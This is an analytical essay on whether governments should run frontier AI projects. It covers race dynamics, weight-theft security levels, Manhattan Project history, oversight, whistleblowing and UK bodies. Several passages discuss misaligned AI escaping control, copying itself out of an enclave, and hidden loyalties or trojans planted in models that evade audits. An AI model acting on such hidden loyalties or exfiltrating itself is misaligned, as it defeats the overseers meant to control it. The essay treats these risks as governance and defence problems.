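When all teams know how capable the others are, the most capable team always wins. If it leads the second team by Δ, it can maintain a safety level of up to Δ/*e*, where *e* measures how hostile the teams are to each other. Above that level, the second team would find it worthwhile to take more risks and overtake it. A leader with a narrow lead over a hostile rival therefore takes very few precautions. Under these conditions, merging five companies into two state projects makes almost no difference to the risk.

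### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is how hard safety is to achieve. In the model, a team can achieve complete safety by working more slowly, but nobody yet knows how to make a much more capable AI reliably safe at any speed. A project with no rivals could work slowly and still fail to make its AI safe, so the model probably overstates the benefit of removing competitors.

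It also treats safety purely as a handicap. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter replied that developers have an incentive to be safe in at least some respects, because their systems have to work in the real world. The same commenter wanted to add a government regulator. If a regulator could enforce a minimum safety level of 0.8, the risk could not exceed 20% however many companies took part, far below the risk after either merger in the example.

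The model also draws every team's capability from the same range, but a merged project would have more chips and researchers than any of the companies that formed it. It assumes, too, that each team is equally hostile to all the others, but American companies may well fear a Chinese victory more than they fear each other's. If so, the five companies would already face some of the hostility that the example attributes to the merger, which would strengthen the case for merging.

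Armstrong and colleagues favoured mergers in most situations, but they recommended joint projects together with shared technology and more trust between nations, all of which reduce enmity. A national project meant to defeat another nation differs from what they recommended.

### Would a state project slow down?

Advocates of a single project often reply that it would widen the American lead over China, and a country further ahead can pause development for longer without being overtaken. This fits the model, in which a larger Δ allows more safety. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts that pooling the West's computing power could speed up American development and so leave more time for a later pause.

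But the American lead over China might not grow. China might respond by merging its own companies, perhaps faster. It might also try to delay the Americans, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most AI chips are made. And a large state project would probably be more bureaucratic than the companies and try fewer ideas. Some people who think AI is advancing too quickly would welcome a slow project, but they can't also count on it to extend the lead.

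A government with a large lead might not use it to pause, either. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Officials who had won public money for a race would find it politically very difficult to announce a year's delay, even with a two-year lead.

If Congress provided anything like the trillions of dollars that Aschenbrenner expected, safety research might receive far more money than it does now. But most of the money would go to chips and power. If that spending made dangerous systems arrive several years earlier, safety researchers would have less time to do their work, even though there would be more of them.

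Competition has some safety benefits that a single project would lose. Companies look for flaws in each other's systems and publish safety research partly to appear more responsible than their rivals. Forethought calls this a race to the top and expects it to offset some of the corner-cutting that competition encourages. It also thinks that regulation could restrain competition between Western companies, and that teams inside a single project might keep racing each other. No one knows how large these effects would be.

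### Protecting models from theft

A state project's lead would be worth little if a foreign government could copy its model. The model's weights are the most valuable thing to steal. According to RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation, GPT-4 is estimated to have cost about $78 million to train, but anyone with the weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A thief could also remove the model's safeguards.

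RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from guessed passwords and a $180 cable that takes over a computer to bribery and armed attack. After interviewing security experts from companies and government, it defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step login, basic training for staff |
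| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on guarded servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on routine operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access |

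The last level was "currently not possible" in 2024, and RAND thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies. Companies were far from reaching it. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a specialist guessed that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, and that the most advanced were perhaps doing some work on SL4. This is hard to check because companies don't publish the information.

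*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft plan for companies to reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029. Contributors included security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. The plan is meant to defend against an attacker with a thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It proposes keeping model weights in small sealed networks, or "enclaves", with a physical limit on how quickly data can leave.

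The limit on outgoing data works because a model's weights are very large and its answers are small. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and an enclave can send out 100 kilobytes a second. That is enough for about 16,000 words a second, but a thief who had broken every other defence would still need almost eight months to copy the weights. The limit would also slow a misaligned AI that tried to copy itself to another computer.

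Thiergart and colleagues are less sure whether companies can ever vet their staff well enough on their own, or will need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. A company can interview an applicant's friends and monitor staff at work, but it has no government clearance system. This gap is probably the best security argument for involving the state, though the state can vet employees without owning the company, as it already does for private arms manufacturers.

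The stronger argument for a single project is that there would be fewer places to steal model weights from. If each of three companies has an independent 20% chance of having its weights stolen, there is a 49% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.8³). A single project would be safer unless its own risk were above 49%. That risk might be much higher than 20%, though, because foreign spies would concentrate on it, and a project that absorbed the staff and buildings of three companies would have as many people to bribe and doors to guard as they did. State ownership does not guarantee good security either. RAND includes US intelligence agencies among the organisations that have invested heavily in security and still suffered serious breaches.

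Forethought expects that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that China would also try harder to steal them, and it couldn't tell which effect would be larger. A single project might therefore do more to keep AI away from criminals and smaller states than from China.

High security also hinders safety research, whoever runs the laboratory. In the plan by Thiergart and colleagues, researchers who study a model's internal calculations have to work inside an enclave, where no code can run until it has passed tests and been digitally signed. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Under such a limit, an outside critic would have little chance of getting access. That could be a serious loss, since engineers at Microsoft pointed out the possible backdoor in the NSA's random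 number generator, and they could do so only because the design was public.

### The Manhattan Project

The best-known government-run project of this kind built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of its physicists, raised the possibility that the heat of an explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. This would release more energy, heat more air and perhaps set fire to the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later called this "the ultimate catastrophe" and said it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk it.

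The physicists compared the energy that these reactions would produce with the energy that hot air loses as radiation. If the losses are always greater, the fire goes out. Hans Bethe's early calculations persuaded most of his colleagues that it would, and three project scientists set out the argument in a 1946 report. They found that even at the worst temperature, more than 100 billion degrees, the losses were about 1.6 times the gains, and no bomb then under consideration could produce such heat. They still wanted more research, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support, but by then the United States had already exploded several bombs.

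This is a fairly good record. A secret military project took a remote danger seriously in the middle of a war, and as far as anyone can tell it got the answer right. But only a few people could check the calculation, and they all worked for the project. Even excellent physicists make mistakes. In 1954 the Los Alamos laboratory, which had designed the first atomic bombs, tested a hydrogen bomb that it expected to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. The explosion was two and a half times as large because the designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The fallout poisoned Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

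The physicists also knew which reactions could take place and could estimate an upper limit for each. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for an AI system much more capable than people, so a state project might be just as careful and still have no reliable way to tell whether its next system was safe.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted people to know only what they needed for their own jobs. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that this secrecy nearly caused an accident at the uranium plant at Oak Ridge. The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never have that much in one place. They did not know that a far smaller amount can start a chain reaction when dissolved in water, because water slows neutrons down. Workers, who knew even less, were storing the solution in tanks. Los Alamos told the Army that it could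 not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there learned how the danger arose, and the Army agreed.

The Manhattan Project's secrecy did not keep the bomb from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets its design, and they copied it for their first test in 1949.

Many scientists had joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was not close to building one. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but almost nobody followed him. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the work continued, now with Japan as the target. In June a group in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which warned of an arms race and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. In July about 70 scientists signed a petition by Leo Szilard asking President Truman not to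 use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. Truman apparently never saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a panel of four physicists formally advised the Interim Committee, which considered nuclear policy for the president. The physicists were not full members, and the committee did not have to follow their advice. The panel supported using the atomic bomb, but many of their colleagues disagreed. The dissenters couldn't appeal to the public, because the bomb's existence was secret.

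These objections were about using a weapon that worked, so they are only indirect evidence of how a state project would treat warnings of an accident. The war with Japan was also a real reason to continue. Still, the project did not slow down after the rival that had justified the hurry turned out not to be racing. This gives some reason to doubt that an American AI project would relax once it was safely ahead of China.

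Several of the scientists later blamed the haste on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a separate body to track China's AI, with no part in building the American system, so that nobody can exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which two hostile states are at greater risk if they know each other's capabilities (67% instead of 50%). But those figures are averages. A leading state that discovers it is far ahead can be more careful than one that doesn't know, and with two states this happens a quarter of the time. The Manhattan Project's leaders were far ahead for years without knowing it. The model also leaves out false beliefs, which are what Hastings-Woodhouse is worried about.

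### Building in ways to stop

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether governments should merge AI development. Using interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, she asks how to make a state project less dangerous if one happens. The paper announces four priorities but lists three. The project should keep measuring how hard alignment is, stay able to abandon the race if the evidence is bad, and plan from the start for what happens after it succeeds. It then recommends seven safety features:

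1. Rules for reporting dangerous capabilities to the leadership, with protection for staff who dissent.
2. Procedures for stopping development, including thresholds fixed in advance.
3. A civilian board of technical experts whose decisions bind the project.
4. Internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe.
5. An office that follows rivals' progress and prepares for diplomatic crises.
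6. Research on how to verify that countries are keeping to an agreement to limit AI.
7. A plan for using AI to do the research, with limits on its authority.

The procedures for stopping a training run are the most detailed. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run by contacting one designated person, who should have no dealings with the model in case it has become good at manipulating people. The staff member might then have an hour to justify the decision, and longer pauses would need senior approval. Toyota similarly lets anyone on the production line pull a cord to stop it. A spy or disgruntled employee might use the rule for sabotage, but requiring senior approval after the first hour would limit the damage.

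The board would vote before training, after the first stage of training, before staff used the model internally, and before the model received new permissions. Each time, the developers would have to present a safety case, which is evidence-based reasoning that the next step was safe enough. American nuclear regulators expect evidence that a reactor design would have a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed these rules would probably have to stop and wait for the science to improve, a delay she thinks it should accept.

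A government that created a project to beat China seems unlikely to accept that. The board would need more power than the nearest nuclear precedent, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose recommendations the Department of Energy must answer but can reject. Congress could grant that power but could also take it away, and a president who wanted the board to approve a training run could pressure its members in many ways.

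Most of the seven features don't depend on having a single project. A company can let its engineers stop a training run, and a law can require a safety case from every developer. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a state project would do better mainly because it could apply one set of thresholds without worrying about less careful competitors at home. A regulator with enough authority could hold several companies to the same thresholds, though neither a regulator nor a state project could impose them on China.

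### One project or several

Forethought concludes that a single Western project would "probably" be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate so much power, but stresses that it is very unsure. It thinks merging the Western companies' projects would do little to reduce the danger of AI escaping human control, because China would speed up and regulation could curb much of the racing between those companies without a merger.

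This judgement partly reflects a view about how likely different disasters are. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do. Someone who thought it was 50% might accept a large concentration of power in exchange for a small improvement in safety. But they would still need to show that a state project would improve safety, and it could either increase or reduce racing and theft. Forethought's later *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a project that several governments would run together. If China took part, this could remove the race between states, but it would require rivals to cooperate on the technology they are competing over.

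Forethought also proposes some intermediate arrangements. A central project could do only the safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training, then let many companies adapt and sell models almost as good as its best one. Or the companies could remain separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. Requiring approval would let the state slow everyone down without developing AI itself, so it has most of the appeal of a single project, and China is less likely to see it as the start of an arms programme.

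A government-run project would also be a large change from current American policy, under which even the 30-day government review of new models is voluntary. The same government would have to either run the project or regulate the companies, and Forethought points out that the success of either approach would depend largely on the government's competence.

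## Who would control an AI system built by the state?

If a government-run project avoided accidents and espionage and built a powerful AI that obeyed the project's leaders, the public would depend on what those leaders wanted.

AI can go wrong in two ways. In a loss of control, the system pursues goals that nobody chose, and nobody can stop it. In a power grab, the system works as intended but obeys a few people who use it against everyone else. Alignment research mainly aims to prevent loss of control, but success at that can make a power grab easier. A general planning a coup, for example, could rely on machines once researchers had made sure they would not ignore his orders or turn on him.

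This isn't a reason to leave alignment unsolved, because the general might still go ahead with machines he wrongly trusted. He would have to give them weapons and authority quickly, with few people left to supervise them, so his attempt to seize power could end with no one controlling them. Developers could also align a system with the law instead of with whoever commands it, but an army or intelligence agency would normally ask for one that obeys the chain of command.

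### How AI could help a small group take over

In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned about hidden loyalties built into AI systems, exclusive access to the most advanced capabilities, and AI that replaces the people whose cooperation leaders need.

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and they sometimes refuse. In December 2024 the president of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the troops were slow to act, and 190 members got in and voted to lift martial law, which ended about six hours after it began. The Constitutional Court later gave some of the credit to reluctant soldiers and police. Machines that followed every order might have cleared the building before the vote.

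Replacing people with AI also makes a plot easier to keep secret. Suppose a coup needs 200 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance is about 90%. The 1% is invented, and real conspirators influence each other, but shrinking the group makes a large difference for any similar figure. Copies of one model also tend to behave alike, so a thousand copies may all obey an order that a few in a thousand soldiers would probably object to.

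A hidden loyalty is a kind of trojan, the planted fault that IARPA's TrojAI programme tried to detect. Someone who controls a model's training, perhaps a minister, a senior engineer or a foreign spy, could teach it to serve its official owner until a particular person needs it for something else. If AI systems help to train their successors, a disloyal model could pass its loyalty on to many later systems.

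Exclusive access to an AI much better than anyone else's could give a few people the equivalent of thousands of expert hackers and strategists, without their having to sabotage anything or recruit anyone. Their opponents would have nothing comparable to help them notice or resist.

| Route to power | Why a military or intelligence project makes it easier | Why a company could also use it |
|---|---|---|
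| Replacing soldiers and officials | The project's leaders already command armed forces or work closely with those who do | It may supply and update the systems that armed forces use |
| Hidden loyalties | Secrecy limits who can inspect the model | A few executives and engineers control training |
| Exclusive access | Officials can legally keep the best models secret, and may face no domestic rival | It can use its best models internally before releasing them |

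State projects have the clearest advantage over companies in replacing soldiers with AI, since companies have no armies to automate. Hidden loyalties in AI systems are a danger in both state and company projects. Exclusive access to powerful AI depends more on how many strong projects exist than on who owns them, which is why Forethought put so much weight on the number of projects.

Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so all of this is speculative. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted nearly 500 conventional coup attempts since 1950. About half succeeded, but very few took place in rich democracies. That record is reassuring only to the extent that those countries will still need many people to run their armies and ministries.

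### The objection to government control

Adam Thierer's R Street Institute essay opposes both outright nationalisation and "soft" versions, including share stakes and profit-sharing. He thinks they all assume that AI is too important to leave to competition. He expects that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical methods to support, and that this would damage free speech and innovation. He prefers broad taxes and general regulations.

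David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, has warned that a government in control of a central AI could use it to watch people and to control what they are told. He fears a future like George Orwell's *1984* more than one like *The Terminator*. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, three large unions sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security in October 2025, alleging that the departments used AI to monitor people for their opinions. Such monitoring would not require the government to own an AI company.

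Thierer groups together measures that carry very different risks. The government's 10% stake in Intel gives it some influence over a chipmaker, but no AI agents that officials could use as a private army. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) also cites the "golden share" that gives the federal government unusual power over U.S. Steel, and treats such stakes as "backdoor nationalization". These stakes could be bad economic policy without making a coup any easier. The objection is strongest against a project in which the same officials command the AI, the police and the armed forces.

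### The reply that companies are unaccountable too

Senator Bernie Sanders has the opposite worry. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he asks whether a few billionaires should decide the future with "virtually no democratic input". He proposes that the largest AI companies give half their shares to a public fund, and the government would get board seats and the power to block decisions.

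The companies' own history gives this argument some support. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) recall that the founders of both companies feared what corporations like Google would do with AI and promised to do better. In their view, commercial pressure then made both companies protect investors instead of the public. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it "might be better" for AGI to be a government project, though he thought this unlikely to happen.

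Ackerman, whose column called for nationalisation in October 2026, objects to a draft bill that Anthropic supports. Under the bill, regulators would block a model's release if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. A threshold for banning a product doesn't make smaller harms legal, so he is unfair to describe the bill as permission for AI to kill up to 50 people. His better point is that some researchers at AI companies say AI might kill everyone, and outsiders can't tell whether they are right or helping to inflate a bubble.

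*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that the companies' owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act, in reply to many readers who thought Ackerman wanted a bailout. This would be very hard legally, because the act mainly lets the president put government orders ahead of others, and Congress let the act's powers to seize property lapse in 1953. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) finds that even Sanders's plan to take half the shares would break the constitutional rule on compensation, and Ackerman's plan would take all of them.

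He also worries that AI companies are becoming part of the "Security State", yet nationalisation would give that state direct command of their systems. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that employers use AI to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that a new owner wouldn't change this. Public ownership also doesn't settle who would give the orders day to day. In the United States it would probably be the president or someone the president can dismiss.

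Adding partners, rather than changing the owner, could make an AI project more accountable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and AI companies train frontier models together. Belfield expects this to be more legitimate and harder to misuse than a project run by one country or by large technology companies. An ally with real access to the system could object to an abuse that American officials had agreed among themselves to hide.

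Both sides are right about the dangers of the arrangement they oppose, but state control is the more dangerous at present. A government can still raid a company's offices, prosecute its executives or cut off its electricity. If the government runs the project, the people who should enforce the law against it may work for the same president as the people running it. Private ownership would lose this advantage if a company's AI became powerful enough to resist the state, so the advantage depends on the government keeping some technical expertise and AI systems of its own.

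### Congress, inspectors and courts

Congress would still oversee a secret American programme. Its committees can question officials and withhold money, but they have to know what to ask. For the Pentagon's most secret programmes, the law lets officials brief only the leaders of the defence committees, usually eight people. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation of war spending, asked about a huge construction project in Washington state. The Secretary of War asked him to leave it alone, and he did. The site was meant to produce plutonium for the atomic bomb, and Truman got a full briefing only after he had become president. Congress already depends on what the agencies tell it about the NSA's classified tests of AI models.

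Committees can also come into conflict with the agencies they oversee. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly accessed computers that Senate staff were using to investigate the CIA's treatment of prisoners.

Inspectors general work inside departments and investigate waste and abuse. They can see classified documents, which makes them more useful here than ordinary auditors. But the Secretary of Defense can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating intelligence matters or operational plans, as long as Congress is notified. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. In September, a judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

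Courts are more independent, but someone has to bring them a case. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to an NSA surveillance programme because the people suing couldn't show that the agency was likely to have monitored them. A few months later Edward Snowden leaked documents revealing another programme, which collected Americans' phone records in bulk. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that this programme was illegal. Before the leak, the public knew too little about it to challenge it effectively.

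### Limits built into the project

The project could divide authority so that no single person could retrain or deploy the model. American nuclear forces similarly require at least two officers to act to launch a missile. This rule protects against a rogue officer but not against the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent. An AI project would need to divide authority at the top too, perhaps with a civilian board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. Agencies could also use models from different suppliers, so that someone who built a hidden loyalty into one wouldn't control them all.

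Developers could train the model itself to refuse unethical orders. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) cites Snowden's advice to design technology for the worst possible case, and argues for models that behave ethically instead of more state control. A model that refused to help with a coup would restore something like the reluctance of the Korean soldiers. But the state would train its own model and could remove the refusals, as the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove its contractual limits. Training a model to obey the law helps only if the model interprets the law independently. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers wrote that the CIA could legally use interrogation methods that most people now regard as torture, and a model that deferred to government lawyers would have treated those methods as legal.

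Auditors could look for hidden loyalties, but TrojAI researchers found no reliable way to rule out a trojan. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) adds evidence that testers who only question a model from outside can miss a planted loyalty. Auditors would do better if they could also examine the training data and a tamper-proof record of every change to the model. Auditors of a secret project would need security clearances, which the executive grants and can withdraw.

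### Whistleblowers

The 2013 forum post *Snowdenizing UFAI* suggested that researchers promise in advance to expose unsafe projects. "UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI", an early term for misaligned AI. The researchers would fight such projects internally, with outside allies or by telling the public. Their promise was meant to make managers distrust their staff even if nobody leaked anything. The post pointed out that after Snowden's leaks, agencies began requiring two people to open sensitive files, which slowed everyone down.

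Commenters found serious problems with the pledge. An agency could hire people who hadn't taken it, leaving the agency with fewer staff who cared about safety. A leak might also make governments hurry and hide the project better. One commenter instead offered money to anyone who suffered a great personal loss after exposing the risks.

Another commenter doubted that managers had much to fear from leaks. About 5 million Americans had security clearances, but he guessed that only 10 or 20 leaks had been made for ethical reasons in two decades. Even 20 would be one for every 5 million person-years. At that rate, a project with 2,000 staff would have a 0.2% chance of such a leak in five years. That is surely too low for a dangerous AI project, because most people with clearances never see anything they want to expose. If only 1% of them do, the chance rises to nearly one in five, though a project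 could still easily go several years without a leak.

American law now lets intelligence staff and contractors take an "urgent concern" about secret work to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 an inspector general judged a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting intelligence director held it back after Justice Department lawyers disagreed. It reached Congress only after public pressure, and Trump later dismissed the inspector general. Congress has since given inspectors general the power to decide what counts as urgent.

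The law also forbids agencies from punishing people for using this route, for example by taking away their clearances. But employees who suffer retaliation generally can't sue, so they have to rely on reviews within the executive branch. Someone who gives secrets to a newspaper can go to prison, even if the secrets reveal wrongdoing.

Company researchers have more freedom to raise concerns than staff on a federal project would. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said publicly that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". A California law protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. The law wouldn't cover the staff of a federal project, and a researcher who resigned from such a project could say very little about why.

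Another problem is that the federal definition of an urgent concern excludes differences of opinion about public policy. If a researcher reported that a project's leaders were reckless to accept a 2% risk of disaster, officials could call this a policy disagreement. Congress could change this by setting binding safety thresholds for the project. A researcher who reported the leaders for ignoring one would then be reporting a violation of the law.

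## Can public funding be kept separate from military control?

Many people who want public money for safe AI also want to keep the armed forces and intelligence agencies from controlling the work, because outsiders would struggle to police a secret state project. Britain has two civilian bodies that attempt this separation, and the United States tried it with nuclear energy in 1946. There are also at least seven proposals for public funding, direction or part-ownership of AI.

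Five questions help to compare funding arrangements: who sets the agenda, who may publish, who may use the results, how secure the work is, and how quickly money is released. Improving one often worsens another. For example, a laboratory secure enough to keep out Chinese spies will also keep out most academics, and a director who can release millions of pounds after one phone call can do so without consulting many people.

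### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI is part of Britain's science department, so a civilian minister sets its remit. In February 2025 that minister, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and announced the change at a security conference in Munich. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists AISI's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and rules out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said AISI's work "won't change". But the same announcement gave it a new team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of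 frontier AI.

AISI's work since its change of name has been fairly reassuring. A few months after the change, it launched the Alignment Project, a grant scheme for alignment research. It has also kept publishing. In April 2026 it released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It has since published a comparison of hacking ability, in which two leading Chinese models that anyone can download performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. By then its American counterpart, CAISI, had stopped publishing such assessments, on instructions from the White House.

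AISI has close ties to the intelligence services, and some of its staff come from them. Transformer reports that AISI's interim director used to be the chief AI officer at GCHQ. AISI's vice-chair, Jade Leung, also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These ties bring in expertise and don't amount to control. But AISI has no legal independence, so a minister could silence it about as easily as the White House silenced CAISI.

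So far, the most serious interference has come from Washington. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, says in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Grants are less exposed to this kind of pressure, because the White House can't easily stop a mathematician in Edinburgh from working on alignment.

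Cavanaugh and Camilleri nevertheless advise AISI against becoming a research funder, because they fear it would overstretch its technical staff. AISI already funds research through the Alignment Project. Another reason to separate testing from funding is that a tester that needs companies' permission to examine their models may hesitate to fund research that embarrasses them, and OpenAI pays for part of the Alignment Project. A funder that never needed access to unreleased models would be freer to support such research.

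### ARIA and the gatekeeper

Parliament gave ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, much more independence. Ministers can't dissolve it before 2032 and don't choose its projects, but they can give it directions on national security grounds.

Its Safeguarded AI programme began with the idea that powerful AI should act on the world only through a mathematical "gatekeeper". Suppose an AI system plans how to balance a power grid. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and set a limit on the probability of a blackout. The AI has to supply a proof that its plan stays within the limit, and a small, trusted program checks the proof. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so people could use the plan without trusting the AI that made it. They would still have to trust the model of the grid, which is hard to make accurate.

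ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered one organisation £18 million for the machine-learning part of the programme, with a deadline of 1 October. The programme director, David Dalrymple, writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that around then he told two colleagues he would probably choose nobody, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the necessary abilities soon. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed during a call. Few government departments could abandon an £18 million competition that quickly. Parliament exempted ARIA from freedom of information law, so the public knows about the decision mainly because ARIA chose to describe it.

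ARIA put the £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. It also cancelled a planned round of trials in physical systems such as energy grids and made cybersecurity the main application, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Nora Ammann, the new programme director, adds in *Safeguarded AI* that countries are now less likely to agree in time that powerful AI must go through a gatekeeper, so the programme aims to make society more resilient instead.

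Both British bodies have moved towards security, though no military or intelligence leader seems to have asked them to. The move is defensible, because AI that can hack is already causing damage and better software would limit that damage. But ARIA now spends less on its original question of how to deploy a dangerous AI safely. ARIA will also give its tools away, so anyone can use them, including the armed forces. Dalrymple hopes frontier developers will train their models on the tools, so the programme may well speed up AI development too.

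### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States made a much larger attempt at civilian control after the Second World War. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have allowed serving officers to run nuclear research and imposed harsh penalties for breaches of secrecy. Many Manhattan Project scientists went to Washington to lobby against it. Senator Brien McMahon proposed a civilian agency, and Congress passed a version of his bill as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

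The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The commission took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories and owned the country's supply of fissile material. But the armed forces kept formal influence through a military committee, which could challenge the commission's decisions and have them taken to the president. Congress added the committee to the bill after news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada alarmed its members. The Act also made information about nuclear weapons and materials secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless the commission released it.

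Weapons dominated the work of the US Atomic Energy Commission, even though civilians ran it throughout. In 1949 its scientific advisers recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, and the commissioners agreed by three votes to two. President Truman overruled them in January 1950. The American stockpile grew from about a dozen weapons in 1947 to more than 18,000 in 1960. The commission at first kept the bombs in its own custody, but the armed forces held most of them by the end of the 1950s. The commission built what the military wanted because the president and Congress wanted it too.

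In 1954 Congress gave the commission a second conflict by telling it both to encourage private nuclear power and to regulate its safety. In tests in Idaho around 1970, most of the emergency cooling water for a small model reactor flowed out through a broken pipe before it reached the core. The model was too crude to prove that a full-sized reactor would fail, but the commission was licensing reactors that relied on similar systems. At public hearings that began in 1972, engineers from its own laboratories said they doubted its safety rules. Some also complained that it had underfunded safety research in favour of a new type of reactor it wanted to promote.

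Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Civilian energy research and weapons production both went to another agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The reform separated the regulator from the promoter, but the department still handles both research and weapons.

### Programmes to build AI

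That history bears directly on Samuel Hammond's essay proposing a Manhattan Project for AI safety, published by the Foundation for American Innovation. Hammond would put officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency, such as NIST, in charge of a joint venture with the leading companies. Most commercial work would continue as before. For models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, companies would have to disclose their plans and accept safety tests and audits. They could train the riskiest models only in government data centres with no connection to outside networks. Academics would get separate sites to study the inner workings of large models.

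One objection is that the project might create a superintelligence by accident. Hammond replies that he would rather test for a sudden leap in ability under controlled conditions, and that a frightening result would give governments solid grounds to stop. This works only if the controls can contain a superintelligence. The Atomic Energy Commission's record suggests another problem, since the same officials would push for bigger models and decide which ones were too dangerous. Hammond also called $24 billion, the cost of the original Manhattan Project in today's money, pocket change for the government. But the four biggest technology companies plan to invest that much about every 12 days in 2026, so the state can no longer get years ahead of them cheaply.

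Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo moon programme to the Manhattan Project as a model. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They argue that secrecy would provoke China and destroy public trust, as they think the association with bombs did for nuclear power. Their proposed open, civilian programme would fund safety research and unfashionable technical approaches, spread AI through schools and small businesses, build power stations, and conduct diplomacy with China.

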